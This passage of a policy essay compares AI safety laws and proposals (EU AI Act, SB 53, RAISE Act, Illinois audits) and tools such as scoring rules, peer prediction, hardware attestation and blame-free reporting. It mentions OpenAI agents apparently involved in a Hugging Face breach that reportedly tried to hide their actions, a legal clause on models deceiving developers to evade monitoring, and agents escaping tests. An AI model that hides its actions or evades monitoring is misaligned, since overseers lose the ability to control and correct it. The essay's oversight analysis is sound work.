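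| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model's risks | By the time the model goes on sale in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Under the AI Act, the EU can penalise a company for giving wrong or misleading answers to a formal request. The Code of Practice also expects signatories to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still binds it.

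None of the three American laws prescribes a particular test. Each developer chooses its tests in its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to violate. A developer can also publish its summary on launch day, when nobody has time to act on it.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A California Assembly analysis lists a late amendment that cut SB 53's maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million. New York's lawmakers also cut their maximum penalties by 90%, to the levels in the table, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the earlier example, a developer that skipped a promised test would gain 12 million dollars and risk losing 1 million. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of 20 billion dollars could be fined up to 600 million.

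All three state laws excuse a developer's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Without this exception, a developer that honestly estimated a risk of 1 per cent and then had an accident might be accused of lying. But the exception also protects some developers that deliberately understate a risk. If a developer believes the risk is 30 per cent and reports 10, a prosecutor would need an internal document or a witness to prove what the developer believed.

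An outside audit could turn up such a document. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the company has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The company may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes freely. It must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the final law's penalties and its 2028 start date for audits, and notes that neither California nor New York requires an outside audit.

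The Illinois audit covers whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. An auditor could report that the developer ran every test it had promised, even if those tests were too easy.

California has also passed two laws about assessors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both. His advisers later proposed requiring companies to undergo independent testing, which suggests that neither law already requires it. If a developer misstated the results of a voluntary assessment, SB 53's ban on false statements could still apply.

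### Reports of incidents

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, and Illinois has the same deadline. The RAISE Act's final amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

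These deadlines penalise developers for disclosing an incident late, but not for being slow to discover it. After the Hugging Face breach, the deadline under any of these laws would have started running only once OpenAI had reason to think its agents were responsible.

That breach may not have been reportable anyway. Under all three state laws, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done, so lawyers could argue about whether that clause applied.

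The reports also do little to help developers pool safety judgements. The states can pass them to other public bodies, but the laws don't set up a way to warn rival developers. Rivals would have to wait for the yearly summaries, from which the states remove anything that identifies a company. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. By then a developer could have released several models with the same fault.

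### Proposals that are not yet law

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. Sponsors from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. Large developers would need a yearly audit and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would have to publish the redacted report.

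Organisations licensed by the government would also assess the largest developers, those with more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI spending over three years. An assessor would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough that the benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risks. The government could revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out not to meet that standard. The assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had ignored.

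This gives the assessor a reason to report a fault even if it annoys the client. It might also encourage long lists of minor warnings, since an assessor that mentions every possible fault cannot be blamed for missing one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined another proposed framework, which centres on requiring developers to let the government's CAISI test a model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the test wasn't finished by a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, relying on government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

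California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 are also only proposals. They would have the state set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let it order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing during training would produce evidence months before a release decision.

### Staff who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in similar roles with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the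 employee every month what they have done about the report.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This matters in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the two sides give different reasons for the dismissals.

However, SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside assessors. Even if Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the law's special protection doesn't cover reports to METR. He would have been better protected if he had taken the same concerns to the attorney general, although the attorney general may not have understood them as well.

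Legislators also removed contractors from the law's protection, according to the Assembly's analysis. An engineer who isn't responsible for safety but notices something odd is covered only by the state's general whistleblower law, which also focuses on reports to public authorities and superiors. The weak warnings that are most useful when pooled get the least protection, because something like an unexplained gap in a log hardly counts as a specific and substantial danger.

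Illinois has similar rules and the same gap for outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects contractors as well as employees, but mainly when they report within the company or to public authorities.

A legislature could close the gap by adding approved assessors to the list. California will soon have a register of AI auditors that it could use. Developers would worry about their trade secrets, so the protection might cover only assessors who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

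### Scoring a stated probability

The law can punish false statements of fact, but a probability is harder to prove false. If a developer reports a 10 per cent risk and nothing happens, this doesn't show that 10 per cent was right, or that the developer believed it.

Scoring rules make it costly to report a probability other than one's own. The best-known comes from Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950:

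penalty = (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a developer believes there is a 30 per cent chance of a serious incident within a year. Its expected penalties are

honest report of 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

shaded report of 10%: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25

In general, a developer that believes *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of

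p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The second part is zero only if the report is honest. A rule with this property is called proper.

The difference of 0.04 is small compared with the value of a launch. If reporting 10 per cent instead of 30 brought a launch forward and earned the developer $10 million, each point of penalty would have to cost more than $250 million to make honesty worthwhile. At that rate, even an honest developer would expect to lose $52.5 million, so few developers would join the scheme unless it also paid them a large fixed sum.

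A second problem is that the report affects whether it can be scored. If a reported risk of 30 per cent stops the release, nobody learns whether the model would have caused the incident.

The incentive is even weaker when disasters are rare. A developer that believes the risk is 1 per cent but reports 0.1 per cent raises its expected penalty from 0.0099 to 0.00998, an increase of less than 1 per cent. A logarithmic rule, which penalises extreme mistakes more heavily, would raise it by about 25 per cent. But under either rule, if the developer released 20 such models, there would be an 82 per cent chance of no disaster, in which case its understated reports would score better than honest ones.

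Organisers could instead score predictions about more common events, such as how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find within 90 days of release. This would build a track record quickly, but a developer might forecast these events honestly and still understate the risk of a catastrophe. Scoring may work better on individual reviewers, who usually gain less than the company does from any one launch.

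### Questions without a known answer

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described peer prediction in 2005. The method scores people on how well their reports predict other people's, so scoring doesn't require waiting to see whether a disaster happens.

Two reviewers separately run the earlier test, which gives a warning 54 per cent of the time for dangerous models and 14 per cent for safe ones. The prior probability that the model is dangerous is 10 per cent. A reviewer who gets a warning should think there is a 26 per cent chance that the other did too, and one who gets a clear result should put that chance at 16 per cent. The organiser converts each report into the matching forecast, 26 or 16 per cent, and applies the Brier score to it, using the other reviewer's report as the outcome. If the other reviewer is honest, someone who hides a warning is scored on a forecast of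 16 per cent while believing 26, and expects a penalty about 0.01 higher than for reporting the warning.

The reviewers can do even better by colluding. If both always report a clear result, each gets a penalty of 0.16², or about 0.03, compared with an average of about 0.15 if both are honest. They don't need to make a deal, because a reviewer who expects the other to say "clear" does best by saying it too. Developers that want to launch already have a reason to settle on that answer.

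Shared errors cause a similar problem. Two reviewers who rely on the same faulty benchmark will predict each other's reports well, and so score well, whether or not they are right about the model.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

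score for an answer = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

This scoring method favours honesty because people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. In Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, five of the 16 employees, or 31 per cent, initially chose an answer that implied a higher risk. If everyone had predicted that 15 per cent would choose that answer, each of the five would have scored log(31 ÷ 15), or about 0.73, and the other 11 about −0.21. Those scores would have given the organisers a reason to take the minority seriously before messaging them.

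The method has had some success with embarrassing questions. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about doubtful research practices. They told some respondents that truthful answers, as judged by this method, would increase a donation to charity. In that group 1.7 per cent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others.

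Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same prior. In a group of 16, one changed answer moves the result by six percentage points. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version in 2012 that works for yes-or-no questions with as few as three people, but it also assumes a common prior and doesn't prevent collusion. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their staff know each other and use similar tests, so these methods are better suited to anonymous surveys within a company than to reports between companies.

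### Proving a result without revealing the model

A developer can also prove that it hasn't misstated a test result. One method uses processors with a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, and the assessor does the same for the test.
2. Both load their files into the protected area in encrypted form.
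3. The processor runs the test and signs a statement containing the two hashes and the score, using a secret key from its manufacturer.
4. Anyone can check the signature without seeing the weights or the questions.

Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype in 2025 and ran standard benchmarks on a Llama model. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent.

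This approach is vulnerable because the developer usually has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. A developer with such keys could forge the signed statement. The test would therefore have to run on computers that the developer doesn't control, or that an inspector has sealed.

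A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer commits to its weights with a hash-like code, runs the model, and computes a proof that the answers came from those weights. An outsider can check the proof without learning the weights. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced each such proof in under 15 minutes for models with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the answers to 1,000 test questions one after another could take up to 250 hours, and frontier models are probably far larger.

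Both methods show only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. They don't show that it was the right test, that the testers tried hard enough, or that the model hadn't seen the questions during training. A developer could still run five tests this way and publish only one, unless it had registered them all. It could also sell a different version of the model from the one it tested, although customers could check this if the public service issued signed statements with the same hash.

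When a developer trusts an assessor with access, letting the assessor repeat the test is simpler than using a proof. Proofs are more useful between rivals or governments that won't give each other access.

### Reporting without blame

Near misses and weak warnings often fall outside reporting laws. The Frontier Model Forum warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

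Aviation faced the same problem. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. Its analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

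*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities to governments, independent experts and each other. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of training and deployment. To prevent free-riding, developers would receive information only if they also contributed. However, a developer might still qualify by reporting trivial findings and withholding serious ones.

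Anonymity is much harder in AI. Thousands of pilots could have written any given report, but a description of agents escaping from a certain kind of test might fit only one of six developers. Pilots can also report to NASA on their own, whereas most AI employees have signed confidentiality agreements. The aviation scheme works alongside compulsory accident investigations and a regulator that can ground aircraft, so the waiver gives pilots a real benefit.

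The state laws offer only part of this bargain. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but SB 53 gives developers no immunity for voluntarily reporting a near miss. A trusted body would also need to be separate from whoever imposes penalties, as NASA is from the FAA. CAISI has the technical staff and no formal power to fine anyone. But if its tests now influence whether the government tolerates a release, developers may hesitate to report their mistakes to it.
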